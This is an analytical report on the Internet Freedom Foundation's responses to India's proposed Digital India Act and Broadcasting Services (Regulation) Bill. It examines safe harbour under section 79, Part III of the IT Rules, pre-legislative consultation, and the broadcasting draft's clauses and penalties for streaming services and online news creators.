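# The Internet Freedom Foundation on India's Digital India Act and Broadcasting Services Bill

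## The organisation, the two ministries and the laws they wanted to replace

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) is an Indian charity that campaigns and goes to court for digital rights. In 2023 two ministries proposed rewriting much of the law on what Indians read, watch and post online, and IFF criticised both proposals. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) wanted a Digital India Act to replace the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (MIB) drafted a Broadcasting Services (Regulation) Bill, which would have replaced the Cable Television Networks (Regulation) Act, 1995 and put streaming services and online news under the same law as television. Neither had become law by late 2026.

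For the Digital India Act, IFF had only slides and ministers' statements to work from, so it had to argue from what they hinted at. For the Broadcasting Bill, it could go clause by clause through the full text that MIB published on 10 November 2023 (the 2023 draft). In July 2024, MIB gave a revised version (the 2024 draft) only to selected parties.

### IFF and its methods

IFF grew out of Save The Internet, a volunteer campaign for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Tactical Tech's *Internet Freedom Foundation* (2023) credits the campaign with gathering more than 1.2 million signatures and leading the telecom regulator to prohibit discriminatory practices by companies on the internet. IFF was formed as a trust on 2 May 2016, according to a court petition in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. IFF is the first petitioner in that case,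 and its trust deed lists legal assistance among its purposes.

Much of its other work is written. It sends submissions to ministries, such as *IFF's comments on Broadcasting Services (Regulation) Bill, 2023* (2023), which asked MIB to withdraw the draft entirely. It also writes briefs for members of parliament before each session. *Parliamentarians' Guide to Digital Rights in India* (Panjiar and Jaiswal, 2023) covered the Digital India Act alongside data protection, surveillance and internet shutdowns. IFF also requests government records and appeals when officials refuse to release them.

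Three people did most of the writing on the two proposals. Apar Gupta, a lawyer and IFF's founding director according to Just Security's *Apar Gupta*, argued in May 2023 that the Digital India Act consultations lacked coherence. Tejasi Panjiar, associate policy counsel, wrote the broadcasting submission and co-wrote the parliamentary brief. Prateek Waghre was policy director in March 2023 and had become executive director by December, when he signed the broadcasting submission. The documents read as advocacy, though the broadcasting submission also praises the draft's measures for disabled viewers.

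### Two ministries and two statutes

Indian ministries draft laws on the subjects assigned to them by rules from 1961, as the Ministry of Law and Justice explained to the lower house of parliament in *Legislative Impact Assessment* (2021). MeitY is responsible for the IT Act, and MIB for television and radio. Streaming fits this division badly because a serial shown on cable falls under MIB's statute, while the same serial streamed to a phone arrives over the internet, which is MeitY's responsibility.

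Panjiar and Waghre, writing in Frontline in March 2023, described the IT Act as the law that regulates e-commerce and transactions. Governments have extended it well beyond that, and MeitY's slides, *Proposed Digital India Act*, list separate rules under the Act on digital signatures, data security, the blocking of content and the duties of intermediaries. The Act was still in force in August 2026, when the home ministry proposed changing which police officers may investigate cybercrime under it (Hindustan Times, *MHA proposes higher rank officers for cybercrime probes*, 2026).

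An intermediary is a service that carries or hosts other people's content. The definition in section 2(w), which Amnesty International (2026) quotes, includes telecom companies, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. Section 79 gives these services a "safe harbour" from liability for what users post, provided they meet duties that the government sets.

Suppose a customer lies in a social media post, saying that a named dentist reuses needles. The dentist can sue the customer for defamation. Section 79 protects the platform if it only hosted the post and carried out its duties. If it neglected those duties, it loses that protection and has to defend the dentist's claim on the merits. A platform with no protection at all would have good reason to delete any post that drew a complaint, even if the post was true. This is the usual reason for considering safe harbour "pivotal to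 ensuring free speech online", as Panjiar and Waghre put it in Frontline.

The 1995 cable law, by contrast, holds the broadcaster responsible for the programme. PRS Legislative Research, an independent non-profit group, says in its brief *The Draft Broadcasting Services (Regulation) Bill, 2023* that the law was meant to protect the public interest and keep content against the national interest off the air. Cable channels must follow a Programme Code written by the government, which bars, among other things, any programme that offends "good taste or decency" or that criticises, maligns or slanders an individual. A committee made up largely of officials can recommend penalties and changes to content, and the government decides. In 2020 MIB proposed amending the 1995 Act, but it later decided to replace it.

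### Part III of the IT Rules, 2021

The government had already tried to regulate streaming and online news before MIB published its 2023 draft. In February 2021 it issued the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules (the IT Rules, 2021). Part III sets a code of ethics for online news publishers and for over-the-top (OTT) services, such as Netflix, which deliver video over the internet. MIB administers Part III, although it falls under MeitY's statute.

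Complaints under Part III go through three tiers. A viewer who objects to an episode first writes to the service that showed it. If the answer does not satisfy her, she can go to a self-regulating body formed by publishers, and from there the complaint can reach an Inter-Departmental Committee set up by the government. According to Mondaq's *India's evolving intermediary framework*, Rule 15 lets the government order a publisher to delete, modify or block content, and Rule 16 allows interim blocking without a prior hearing in urgent cases. Rule 18 requires publishers to give MIB information about themselves.

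IFF objected that Part III had no basis in the IT Act and that nobody had consulted the public on it. News publishers took similar complaints to court. PRS Legislative Research lists three High Courts that stayed parts of the rules in 2021: Kerala on 10 March, Bombay on 14 August and Madras on 16 September. The Bombay judges observed that a writer or editor who had to obey the cable Programme Code could not criticise a person over his public life. But in June 2021 the Delhi High Court refused a stay to the publishers of The Wire, The Quint and Alt News, according to Firstpost's *Delhi HC refuses to stay new IT rules for digital news media*.

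A stay suspends a rule until the court decides the case, so none of these orders settled whether Part III is lawful. Panjiar and Jaiswal report that the Bombay and Madras orders suspended the code of ethics and the three tiers but not Rule 18. MIB kept sending notices under Rule 18, and 3,101 publishers and 57 OTT services supplied their details. IFF's brief presents this as MIB acting "despite stay order", which is a slight overstatement, because no court had stayed the rule that MIB was using. Its better point is that MIB was gathering the details to run a system that the courts had suspended.

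The litigation has moved slowly. A Delhi High Court (2024) order of 14 October lists petitions against MeitY by the News Broadcasters Association and by the Digital News Publishers Association, which had also brought the Madras case. In 2026 SFLC.in, an Indian legal services group, wrote that multiple challenges to Part III were still pending.

### The constitutional test

IFF measures all of these laws against Article 19 of the Constitution. Article 19(1)(a) gives citizens freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) allows reasonable restrictions only on these grounds: the sovereignty and integrity of India, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, decency or morality, contempt of court, defamation, and incitement to an offence. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the same grounds govern broadcasting. PRS Legislative Research points out that they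 do not include "public interest".

A restriction can also fail because its wording is too broad. IFF relies here on *Romesh Thappar v. State of Madras* (1950), in which the Supreme Court considered laws worded to cover both restrictions the Constitution permits and restrictions it forbids. If a court cannot separate the two, it cannot uphold the law even for the permitted cases.

The Programme Code bans programmes that criticise, malign or slander an individual. Article 19(2) lists defamation, which includes slander, as a ground for restricting speech, but it does not list criticism. The ban is therefore vulnerable under the reasoning in *Romesh Thappar*, and a promise to enforce it only against slander would not obviously save it. I would call this the strongest part of IFF's case if the Code had not governed cable television since the 1990s.

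IFF also quotes the 1995 judgment for the view that broadcasting media should be under public control "as distinct from Government". The same passage calls for statutory corporations with a legal duty to present balanced views, so it supports an independent regulator better than no regulator.

IFF worries so much about delegated legislation, the rules that the executive makes under powers in an Act, because the Article 19 test can only be applied to a written text. If an Act says only that broadcasters must follow a code "as may be prescribed", members of parliament cannot compare the code with Article 19(2) before they vote, because there is no code yet. Parliament can avoid this problem by putting the limits in the Act, as the Cinematograph Act, 1952 does for films, with grounds that follow Article 19(2). The gap is an old one, since the 1995 cable law gives no such guidance.

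Courts can strike down a rule after it is made. In April 2023 the government amended the IT Rules, 2021 to provide for a fact-check unit, which could label online content about the government's business fake, false or misleading. A platform that failed to act on flagged posts risked losing its safe harbour. The Bombay High Court struck down the amendment in 2024 because its restrictions went beyond Article 19(2), according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023*. The Supreme Court refused to stay that judgment on 10 March 2026, according to Informist's *SC refuses stay on HC fact-check unit order* (2026), but the government's appeal was still open nearly three years after the amendment.

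### Consultation and access to records

Under the Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy, which a committee of senior officials adopted in January 2014, ministries are also supposed to show their plans to the public before a bill reaches the cabinet. According to the text in the Department of Telecommunications' *Policy on pre-legislative consultation* (2014), a ministry should publish "the draft legislation or at least the information" about it for a minimum of 30 days. That information may include the reasons for the law, its essential elements, its cost and its likely effect on fundamental rights. A draft needs an explanatory note in simple language, and the ministry should post a summary of the comments it receives. It may also hold meetings in any form it chooses.

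The words "or at least the information" allow a ministry to comply without releasing a draft. IFF sometimes reads the policy broadly. In Frontline, for example, Panjiar and Waghre associate it with publishing the comments themselves and inviting counter-comments, but the policy's paragraph on feedback mentions only a summary.

Compliance with the policy has been poor. The Hindu counted 301 bills since it began, of which 227 reached Parliament without prior consultation. At least 40 of the other 74 missed the 30-day minimum. The policy has no statutory force. In February 2022 the law minister, Kiren Rijiju, told the upper house that paragraph 11 lets a ministry skip consultation if it considers it not feasible or desirable. He added that the law ministry keeps no record of compliance, as PTI's *Ministries have sufficient leeway to forego pre-legislative public consultation* reported. IFF can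 therefore cite a breach of the policy in its arguments, but it probably has no legal remedy.

The Right to Information Act, 2005 (the RTI Act) does have statutory force. Citizens can request records that a public authority holds and appeal against a refusal, eventually to the Central Information Commission. In one such appeal, the commission told MIB to hand over its list of the publishers that had supplied details under Rule 18. Section 4 also requires authorities to publish certain material without being asked, and IFF cited it when calling on MIB to release working-group papers and minutes.

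RTI requests can return incomplete records, and they cannot produce a document that a ministry never wrote. When IFF requested copies of the public's comments on the 2023 draft, MIB first replied that it could not disclose them without the commenters' consent. It also asked for Rs 934 to copy 417 pages that it was willing to share, The Wire reported, and IFF found that some comments were missing from the set.

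### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

- 17 November 2022: IFF asks MeitY for open consultation on the expected Digital India Bill, in *Our letter to MeitY* (2022).
- 9 March 2023: MeitY holds a consultation meeting on the Digital India Act in Bengaluru.
- May 2023: MeitY holds a further meeting on the Act.
- 10 November 2023: MIB publishes the 2023 draft, with comments due by 9 December, according to Alternative Law Forum's *Letter expressing concerns on process of consultation* (2023).
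- 7 December 2023: IFF asks MIB to withdraw the 2023 draft.
- 15 January 2024: The extended comment period ends, according to SabrangIndia.
- July 2024: MIB gives the 2024 draft to selected parties.
- 9 August 2024: SFLC.in (2024) writes to MIB asking for an inclusive public consultation.
- August 2024: MIB allows comments until 15 October, according to Inc42's *Govt Withdraws Controversial Broadcasting Bill, To Float Fresh Draft*.
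- March 2026: MeitY proposes extending Part III to news that ordinary users post, in *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026).
- 29 April 2026: Comments on MeitY's proposal fall due, according to Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026).
- June 2026: MIB publishes draft television and radio rules under the Telecommunications Act, 2023, according to IANS's *Govt unveils draft rules to simplify broadcasting regulations* (2026).
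- July 2026: MeitY's top official says India may need a dedicated AI law, according to Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*.
- 22 August 2026: An official says MeitY may separately notify a rule making its advisories binding on intermediaries, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).
- 26 October 2026: The telecom regulator sends MIB recommendations on free internet TV channels, according to Hindustan Times' *Telecom regulator proposes licences, other new rules for free internet TV channels* (2026).

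## The Digital India Act, known only from slides and statements

MeitY held its first consultation on the Digital India Act in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023. It released its presentation the next day, according to Inc42's *Digital India Act* (2023), so the public could not study it before the meeting. The 29 slides of MeitY's *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023) include a ten-part index for the law, from a preamble to "Miscellaneous", but no clauses.

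### What MeitY presented in Bengaluru

MeitY's main complaint about the IT Act was its age. About 5.5 million Indians were online in 2000, compared with 850 million in 2023. The ministry listed harms that it thought the Act did not cover, such as cyberstalking and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). It also complained that the Act lacked "distinct regulatory approaches for harmful and illegal content". This distinction matters because a post can be harmful but lawful, and harm as such is not among the grounds for restricting speech in Article 19(2) of the Constitution. MeitY did not explain what should happen to such a post.

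MeitY proposed a "principles & rule-based approach" for the new law. Parliament would pass general principles, and the government would then make detailed rules that it could change quickly. This could help the law keep up with technology, but it would also mean delegated legislation on almost every subject in the Act. The proposed principles were headings such as "Open Internet" and "Online Safety and Trust", which put no limit on what a rule could restrict. MeitY also mentioned upholding citizens' rights under Articles 14, 19 and 21 of the Constitution, but did not make clear whether it meant to hold platforms or the government to them.

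The slides name nine kinds of intermediary: e-commerce, digital media, search engines, gaming, AI, OTT platforms, telecom providers, advertising technology and the largest social media services. MeitY wanted separate rules for each. Below the list, it asked, "Should there be 'Safe Harbour' at all for intermediaries?" Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the minister of state for IT, put the question more mildly in person, asking who should have safe harbour if there was a need for it, according to Index on Censorship's *Looking forward challenges facing online speech regulation in India* (2024).

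MeitY proposed "age-gating by regulating addictive tech" for children and a ban on tracking them for advertising. It did not specify an age limit or a method of checking age. A platform cannot identify its 15-year-old users without checking every user's age, and MeitY did not discuss how much privacy adults would lose as a result.

The proposal on false news is the hardest to interpret. MeitY wrote that platforms' "discretionary moderation of fake news" should be "critically examined and regulated" under the right to free speech, which suggests it worried that platforms remove too much. A few slides later, it reported that WhatsApp had banned 9.72 million Indian accounts and YouTube had removed 5.6 million videos worldwide, then added, "but that's not enough !" A platform would struggle to act on both complaints unless somebody else decided what was false. The fact-check amendment of April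 2023, which the Bombay High Court later struck down, would have given that job to a government unit.

### The wording on AI

MeitY wanted to protect AI innovation, give users rights "against automated decision making", and have digital companies periodically assess the risks of their algorithms. Its plan for high-risk AI systems takes up one bullet point, which begins "Definition and Regulation of hi-risk AI systems through legal, institutional quality testing framework". The framework is meant "to examine regulatory models, algorithmic accountability, zero-day threat & vulnerability assessment" (a zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before the developer has a fix). The bullet point also lists "AI based ad-targeting, content moderation etc."

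MeitY promised a definition of high-risk AI but did not supply one. Software that decides which hospital patients to treat first and software that recommends shoes could both qualify, because the wording has no criteria for what a system is used for, how capable it is or how many people it affects. MeitY also did not say who would test systems, whether a developer would have to pass before releasing one, or what would happen if it failed. In an annexure, MeitY instead used the term "high risk automated-decision making systems", which is a different category because it could include a simple formula that rejects loan applicants and exclude a chatbot that makes no decisions.

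The list of intermediaries also includes AI, but safe harbour covers what other people say, and a chatbot composes its own replies. If a chatbot tells a user that a named dentist reuses needles, the dentist may have no other speaker to sue. MeitY did not indicate how its AI class would deal with this.

### What IFF asked for

Before the slides existed, IFF had already urged MeitY to consult openly on the Digital India Bill and a data protection law. Its letter of 17 November 2022 responded to press reports that drafts of both were about to appear. MeitY published the data protection draft the following day but did not disclose the comments it received, as Panjiar and Jaiswal later complained. This probably explains why IFF kept raising the publication of comments.

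IFF's fullest response to the Bengaluru meeting is Panjiar and Waghre's March 2023 article in Frontline. They put "public" consultation in quotation marks because MeitY had released neither a draft nor a white paper. They also noted that a draft had been expected in May 2022 and then in December 2022, and that both dates had passed without one. They did not oppose a new law, and they accepted that online harms had become more common and more complex, but they doubted that regulation, content moderation and penalties were the only answers. They also warned that a single law covering everything would overlap with the work of the finance, competition and consumer protection regulators.

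In that article, they demanded that MeitY keep safe harbour, give people at least 30 days to comment, publish the comments and allow counter-comments. They cited Britain's Online Safety Bill and the EU's Digital Services Act (which they call the "Digital Safety Act") as models, praising the consultations more than the laws.

MeitY held its second meeting in May 2023. On 19 May, Apar Gupta said in a talk at an event called MarketsNama that the consultations lacked coherence. In their July brief, Panjiar and Jaiswal cite the talk and call the possible removal of safe harbour one of the more contentious subjects of the two meetings. By then, some of the most specific information about the law was coming from the press. To tell members of parliament which content it might cover, they had to rely on news reports, including one from NDTV in June whose headline was that the Bill would "ban 11 types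 of content".

IFF spelled out its demand for a white paper in its brief for the budget session of early 2024, when there was still no draft of the Act. IFF wanted the paper to state the harms the government had considered, the results of any cost-benefit analysis, and the options for dealing with each problem, with the government's position on each. It also wanted MeitY to study the gaps in the IT Act first, so that a new law would not repeat them.

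The lack of a finished bill in March 2023 is a weak complaint. MeitY planned to compare foreign laws, write a bill, consult experts and the public, and then go to the cabinet. The Bengaluru meeting therefore came earlier than the plan required, and consulting people before drafting is usually a good thing. However, the plan had no dates, and the team in charge of it had no place for anyone representing users. Its members were the minister of state, government officials and lawyers, one outside legal expert and one outside expert from industry.

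The white paper is the better demand because it suits that early stage and the slides are no substitute for it. As evidence of harm, MeitY offered press headlines and counts of removed accounts and videos. Those counts measure how much platforms delete, and by MeitY's own account spam was among the top reasons for removal at both YouTube and Meta. The slides contain no estimate of costs and no comparison of alternatives, even for safe harbour, though a ministry seriously considering abolishing it could have been expected to describe a replacement.

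IFF said very little about the AI provisions. The Frontline article mentions AI only as one of the new classes of intermediary, and neither brief discusses high-risk AI in its passage on the Act. IFF came closest in a separate passage on deepfakes in the 2024 brief. In December 2023 MeitY had sent platforms an advisory telling them to follow the existing rules, and the press then reported that it was considering new ones. IFF again objected to the process, warning against hasty measures based on "a few closed-door meetings with technology platforms". IFF made a submission on AI in 2025, two years after the slides, but it addressed the government's draft AI governance guidelines, not the Act. In its responses to the Act, IFF took no position on the questions that MeitY left open in 2023, such as who should test a high-risk system and when.

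### Should platforms that rank content keep safe harbour?

IFF defended safe harbour briefly in 2023. Panjiar and Waghre wrote that fundamental changes to section 79 could harm innovation and freedom online, but they did not address the government's main argument, which concerns what a platform does with a post after the user uploads it. *Safe Harbour Protection* (Dhawan, 2023), which defends the protection, describes the government's view that platforms are no longer "dumb pipes" between sender and receiver and now actively choose what people see. In November 2026 a senior official made a similar argument to Business Standard, saying that a company whose algorithms rank, promote or suppress a post "has an active role in deciding its fate" (*Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms*, 2026).

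This argument has some merit. If a platform's software recommends the customer's lie about the dentist to 50,000 people in the same city, the platform has done damage that the customer could not have done alone. Section 79 itself protects services that do not choose who receives a message, and a recommendation system arguably does choose.

But software can spread a post widely without anyone at the company knowing whether it is true. If the company had to answer in court for every post its software ranked, it would still have good reason to delete true warnings about dentists along with the false ones. The argument that platforms are no longer passive is a good reason to regulate how they rank posts, but a much weaker reason to treat them as if they had written them. A second official asked Business Standard who should be responsible if a platform inadvertently shows explicit content to a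 user under 18. A rule on what platforms may recommend to children would address that directly, and MeitY's 2023 slides already contained the beginnings of one.

The November 2026 proposal is also broader than the argument for it justifies. Officials said that only peer-to-peer messaging services that do not interfere with content would be exempt. Under that description, the proposal would cover even a small hobby forum with no legal department, because putting the most popular replies at the top is also ranking content by algorithm.

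Others took a middle position in 2023. Speakers at a discussion organised by the Broadband India Forum called safe harbour "core to the possibilities of the internet" and said that the government could attach conditions to it but should not remove it, according to *Stakeholders Air Reservation Over Government's Plan to Remove Safe Harbour Provisions*. The law firm Khaitan & Co predicted roughly that result in *The Digital India Act* (2023), saying that protection would depend on continuing compliance with specific duties for each kind of intermediary.

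This falls short as a compromise because safe harbour is already conditional. A platform loses this protection if it helps someone commit an unlawful act, or if it leaves unlawful content up after a court order or government notice. *India May Scrap Safe Harbour for Social Media Platforms* (Raj, 2026) notes that in 2015 the Supreme Court required platforms to remove content only after such an order or notice, so that they would not have to judge every private complaint. The important questions are which conditions the government adds and how easily it can add more.

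The government has added several measures since the slides. In October 2025 it formalised Sahyog, a home ministry portal through which many agencies and state governments can send takedown notices. IFF predicted that Sahyog would soon become "the primary censorship tool", according to Human Rights Watch, because it is quick and involves no hearing, independent review or public disclosure. In February 2026 the government cut the time for removing unlawful content from 36 hours to three. Draft rules from March 2026 would also make compliance with MeitY's written advisories a condition of safe harbour, ThePrint (2026) reported.

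Politicians have also threatened to withdraw the protection. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee warned Meta that it could lose safe harbour unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised for the brief removal of a video from Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Facebook page, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of 'safe harbour' protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). The committee was objecting to a removal, although Section 79 deals with liability for posts that a platform leaves up.

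IFF's 2023 demand therefore has a gap. A government could retain section 79, as IFF asked, and still get most of the removals it wanted by adding conditions one at a time. IFF objected to such conditions when they appeared, but in its statements on the Digital India Act it asked for safe harbour to stay without saying which conditions would be acceptable. The 2015 judgment would have been a natural standard to use.

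### What became of the proposal

MeitY has never published a draft of the Act, although an undated headline on the government's Digital India website quotes Chandrasekhar as saying that the draft "is ready, will be out soon". In 2026, the main subjects of the slides came up again separately.

The first was AI-generated content. In February 2026 the government amended the IT Rules, 2021 to regulate what it calls "synthetically generated information", including how platforms must label it. According to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026), IFF objected that the final rules contained sweeping prohibitions missing from the draft put out for comment. It also said the "impossibly short timelines" for removal would rule out meaningful human review and push platforms towards automated decisions.

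The complaint about consultation is more serious here than it was in Bengaluru. In 2023 people had too little to comment on, but nothing became binding as a result. In 2026 the government enacted a different text from the one people had commented on. The point about timing is also hard to dismiss. Three hours may be enough to recognise a fake nude image of a real person, but it is rarely enough to find out whether a video of a politician is satire, or faked at all.

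Regulation of high-risk AI has moved more slowly. In July 2026 the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said that new rules under existing laws had been adequate for the first problems with AI, such as deepfakes, but that "we may need to make a new law". Kumar reports that Krishnan gave no timeframe and said a conversation about it had begun. More than three years after promising to define high-risk systems, MeitY had still not proposed a law containing a definition.

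Safe harbour was the last issue to return. Open Magazine's *Meta Under Fire* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government told Meta it might not count as an intermediary at all, because its algorithms determine who receives content. By November officials were saying that withdrawing safe harbour from platforms that rank content would require an amendment to the IT Act. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if ranking already put Meta outside the definition of an intermediary, the government would not need an amendment to remove its protection. The second position is more cautious and would at least give Parliament a vote.

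The November discussions cover two other ideas. One is to give the government advance notice of major product changes, according to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech* (2026). The other would let people ask a platform to remove deepfakes or non-consensual images of themselves without first going to the police or a court. The second idea meets a real need, and the government could adopt it without changing safe harbour for other content.

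Officials told Business Standard that the talks were preliminary and that they would consult stakeholders. MeitY did not reply to the newspaper's questions. SFLC.in (2026) issued a statement on the plan on 6 November. IFF does not appear to have published a response by early December, although it had argued in Frontline against what the plan would do to social media platforms. The officials spoke of amending the IT Act, the law that the Digital India Act was supposed to replace.

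## What the broadcasting drafts say about streaming, news and online creators

The 2023 draft of the Broadcasting Bill had 48 clauses and three schedules, which gave the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) far more detail to comment on than MeitY's slides had. On 7 December 2023, IFF asked MIB to withdraw the draft, commented on 21 of its clauses, and opposed putting streaming and online news under the same rules as cable television and radio.

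The draft's text supports many of IFF's objections. Some are based on misreadings, and in at least one place IFF understated how harsh the draft was.

### Why MIB wanted one law

Several statutes and sets of guidelines governed broadcasting. In an explanatory note to its *Broadcasting Services (Regulation) Bill, 2023* (2023), the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting argued that a single law would make the rules clearer, protect consumers and create a level playing field. Anurag Thakur, then the information and broadcasting minister, promised "a unified, future-focused approach", according to JURIST's *India government introduces draft bill to regulate broadcasting and digital media* (2023). PRS Legislative Research reports that the ministry's key concern was that content was treated differently on different platforms.

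That concern is reasonable, since a television channel may have to cut a scene that a streaming rival can show. But the draft would have created new differences. PRS points out that a streaming service would have had to check a film before showing it, while a video-hosting site might have had to act on the same film only after a complaint. The Bill would also have covered news websites but not printed newspapers carrying the same story.

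IFF replied that cable television follows a "push model", in which the channel decides what to air and viewers can only switch away, while streaming follows a "pull model", in which viewers pick what they watch. A strict code makes more sense for a channel that a child might come across than for a film that an adult has searched for.

This is a good argument for different rules, but a weaker one for keeping streaming out of the law. If a documentary falsely accuses someone of fraud, the damage is the same whether viewers chose the programme or not. Clause 19 already allowed separate codes for scheduled and on-demand services. IFF also objected to the clauses on content ratings and access controls, saying they could reduce a programme's reach. That objection fits poorly with the pull model, because ratings help viewers choose.

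IFF had a stronger case when it asked for evidence. MIB's note describes a growing industry with about 165 million subscribers, but it does not identify any harm from streaming or estimate what the new duties would cost. IFF wanted a white paper covering the alternatives, as it had wanted for the Digital India Act.

Accessibility, which IFF welcomed, was probably the best argument for a single law covering broadcasting and streaming. Clause 23 let MIB issue accessibility guidelines on subtitles, audio description and sign language, and deaf viewers need subtitles however they watch a programme. IFF suggested phasing the measures in to limit the cost.

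### What a streaming service would have to do

Clause 16(2) required an OTT service to notify the government of its operations within a month of the law taking effect, or within a month of the service reaching a set number of Indian subscribers or viewers. MIB left that number to later rules. IFF complained that companies could not tell whether they would qualify and that the government could change the number at will. It asked MIB to at least state the principles for setting the number.

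Small services had another reason to worry, which IFF did not mention. The threshold seems to have exempted them only from the duty to notify. Clause 17 let the government relax any requirement of the Act for services below the threshold, to spare them hardship, and it would not have needed that power if they were already exempt from the whole Act.

Clause 19 required every programme to follow a Programme Code and every advertisement an Advertisement Code, both of which the government would write later. IFF feared codes like the one for cable television. MIB could have written much milder codes, but the Bill did not require it to. Prateek Waghre made the same complaint about both drafts in August 2024, telling Fatimah (2024), in *India*, that "the parent act doesn't place any limitations".

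Clause 24 required each broadcaster to set up a Content Evaluation Committee of "eminent individuals" representing groups such as women, minorities and scheduled castes (communities that India's caste system has historically excluded). The broadcaster could show only programmes that the committee had certified, unless the government exempted that type of programme. IFF argued that most companies already review their content and that publishing the members' names could expose them to threats.

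Complaints about programmes already shown went through three tiers, much as they do under Part III of the IT Rules, 2021. Each broadcaster had to appoint a complaints officer and join a self-regulatory organisation, and a new Broadcast Advisory Council formed the top tier. The government could also refer a complaint straight to the Council.

### A journalist with a YouTube news channel

Suppose a journalist leaves her newspaper and lives on the advertising income from a YouTube news channel. Clause 20(1) would cover her because it applied the codes to anyone who broadcasts news online, including through social media, "as part of a systematic business, professional, or commercial activity". Clause 20(2) extended the provisions for OTT services to her "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes. Agrawal (2024), in *Confusion persists over digital news content*, reports Hindustan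 Times' interpretation that independent journalists like her would have the same obligations as Netflix.

Taken literally, the 2023 draft would require a person who posts news videos alone to have a complaints officer, join a self-regulatory organisation and get each video certified by a committee of eminent people before uploading it. PRS also warned that a single individual might have to set up a committee. Waiting for certification could delay coverage of an event such as a flood until it was over. The draft allowed the government to exempt news from certification but did not itself exempt it.

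Other duties are less clear. IFF could not tell whether news publishers would get a viewer threshold like the one for OTT services. The draft also did not explain which changes were "necessary" for a business with one employee. Its sole employee could act as her own complaints officer, but she could hardly form a committee representing several social groups. Her former newspaper might escape these duties, because clause 20 excluded "publishers of newspapers", which could be read to include a newspaper's YouTube channel.

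IFF also said that two clauses contradicted each other, leaving the Bill's scope ambiguous. Clause 2(y) excluded social media services and their users from the definition of an OTT service, while clause 20(1) covered people who broadcast news through social media.

The two clauses can be reconciled if clause 2(y) keeps social media users out of the OTT category and clause 20(2) brings those who publish news back in. A comedian on YouTube would then be free of the Bill's duties, while a journalist there would have nearly all of them. IFF also called this result discriminatory. That objection is stronger than the one about ambiguity, because a better definition would remove the ambiguity but still leave news as the only social media content the Bill regulated.

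IFF's broadest warning was that clause 20 would reach "even individuals who choose to share news through online blogs or platforms". The clause's reach depends largely on the phrase "systematic business, professional, or commercial activity", which the draft did not define. Someone who posts a news clip for friends is not conducting a business. Clause 39, on future technologies, used a similar phrase and expressly excluded individuals without such "systematic activity", which suggests that MIB did not mean to regulate casual posters.

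People who earn a little are harder to classify. An accountant who writes a weekly blog on city politics and makes Rs 300 a month from advertisements has arguably started a commercial activity. IFF's warning is fair in her case, but it is too broad when applied to everyone who shares news.

### Fines and prison terms

The penalties in the 2023 draft varied widely. The table shows maximum amounts, and a lakh is 100,000. The last column applies to "micro" businesses, which have a turnover of up to Rs 500 lakh and investment of up to Rs 100 lakh, if they have registered or notified.

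| Contravention | First time | Repeat | Registered micro business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the codes, for OTT services and online news | Rs 20,000 | Rs 1 lakh | No reduction |
| Not disclosing committee members' details | Rs 50 lakh | Rs 250 lakh | Rs 1 lakh, then Rs 5 lakh |
| Showing uncertified programmes | Rs 100 lakh | Rs 500 lakh | Rs 2 lakh, then Rs 10 lakh |
| Not joining a self-regulatory organisation | Rs 100 lakh | Rs 500 lakh | Rs 2 lakh, then Rs 10 lakh |
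| Operating without registration | Rs 10 lakh, two years in prison, or both | Rs 50 lakh, five years in prison, or both | Not available |

IFF wrote that a service that failed to notify the government would pay Rs 50 lakh and then Rs 250 lakh. This appears to be a mistake, because the relevant entry covers "Not intimating the Central Government" of "the names, credentials and other details" of committee members.

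The penalty for failing to notify was probably harsher than it appeared. Clause 2(hh) defined registration to include an "intimation", the draft's word for notification, so a service that never notified could count as operating without registration and face prison. MIB seems to have read the draft this way too. In July 2024 it told companies that the new version no longer had criminal penalties for OTT and digital news services that failed to notify, according to *MIB adds new provisions to draft broadcasting bill* (Agrawal, 2024).

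PRS notes that a 2023 law had just removed prison terms for similar offences under the cable statute. In its note, MIB lists decriminalisation among the suggestions it had received and acknowledged.

IFF also did not mention the reduced fines for small businesses, which matter a great deal for the journalist. If she had notified the government, she could be fined at most Rs 2 lakh for her first uncertified video, which is 2% of the Rs 100 lakh maximum but still serious for a one-person channel. If she had not notified, even because her channel was below the threshold, she might count as unregistered and face the full Rs 100 lakh. The draft could therefore have punished the smallest channels most heavily, though MIB presumably did not intend this.

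The fines for content were low by comparison. The government could fine her at most Rs 20,000 for a first breach of the Programme Code, but her self-regulatory organisation could fine her up to Rs 5 lakh for the same breach.

### Who decides whether a programme breaks the code?

Suppose a viewer complains that an online creator's video maligns a minister, and the complaint reaches the Broadcast Advisory Council. Under clause 28, the Council could only make a recommendation. The government would then decide whether to order the creator to delete or change the video, display an apology or pay a fine. PRS points out that the draft gave her no appeal against that order, although it allowed appeals against penalties for other breaches. PRS also sees a conflict of interest, because the government would be judging news critical of itself.

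Clause 27 provided for a Council of eleven members: an independent chairperson with at least 25 years of experience in media or a related field, five officials from named ministries, and five "eminent independent persons". Officials would have been a large minority, which does not support IFF's statement that the Council "predominantly includes government representatives".

The Editors Guild of India, which represents newspaper and magazine editors, made a bigger mistake by describing the Council as "headed by a bureaucrat" in its statement, which appears in SabrangIndia's *Broadcasting Bill adverse to freedom of speech & freedom of press*. The annexure to the same submission correctly called the chairperson independent. The Guild prepared that annexure with IFF's support, and much of it matches IFF's comments word for word, so the two submissions are not independent analyses. The Guild asked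 MIB to put the draft on hold and consult, a milder request than IFF's.

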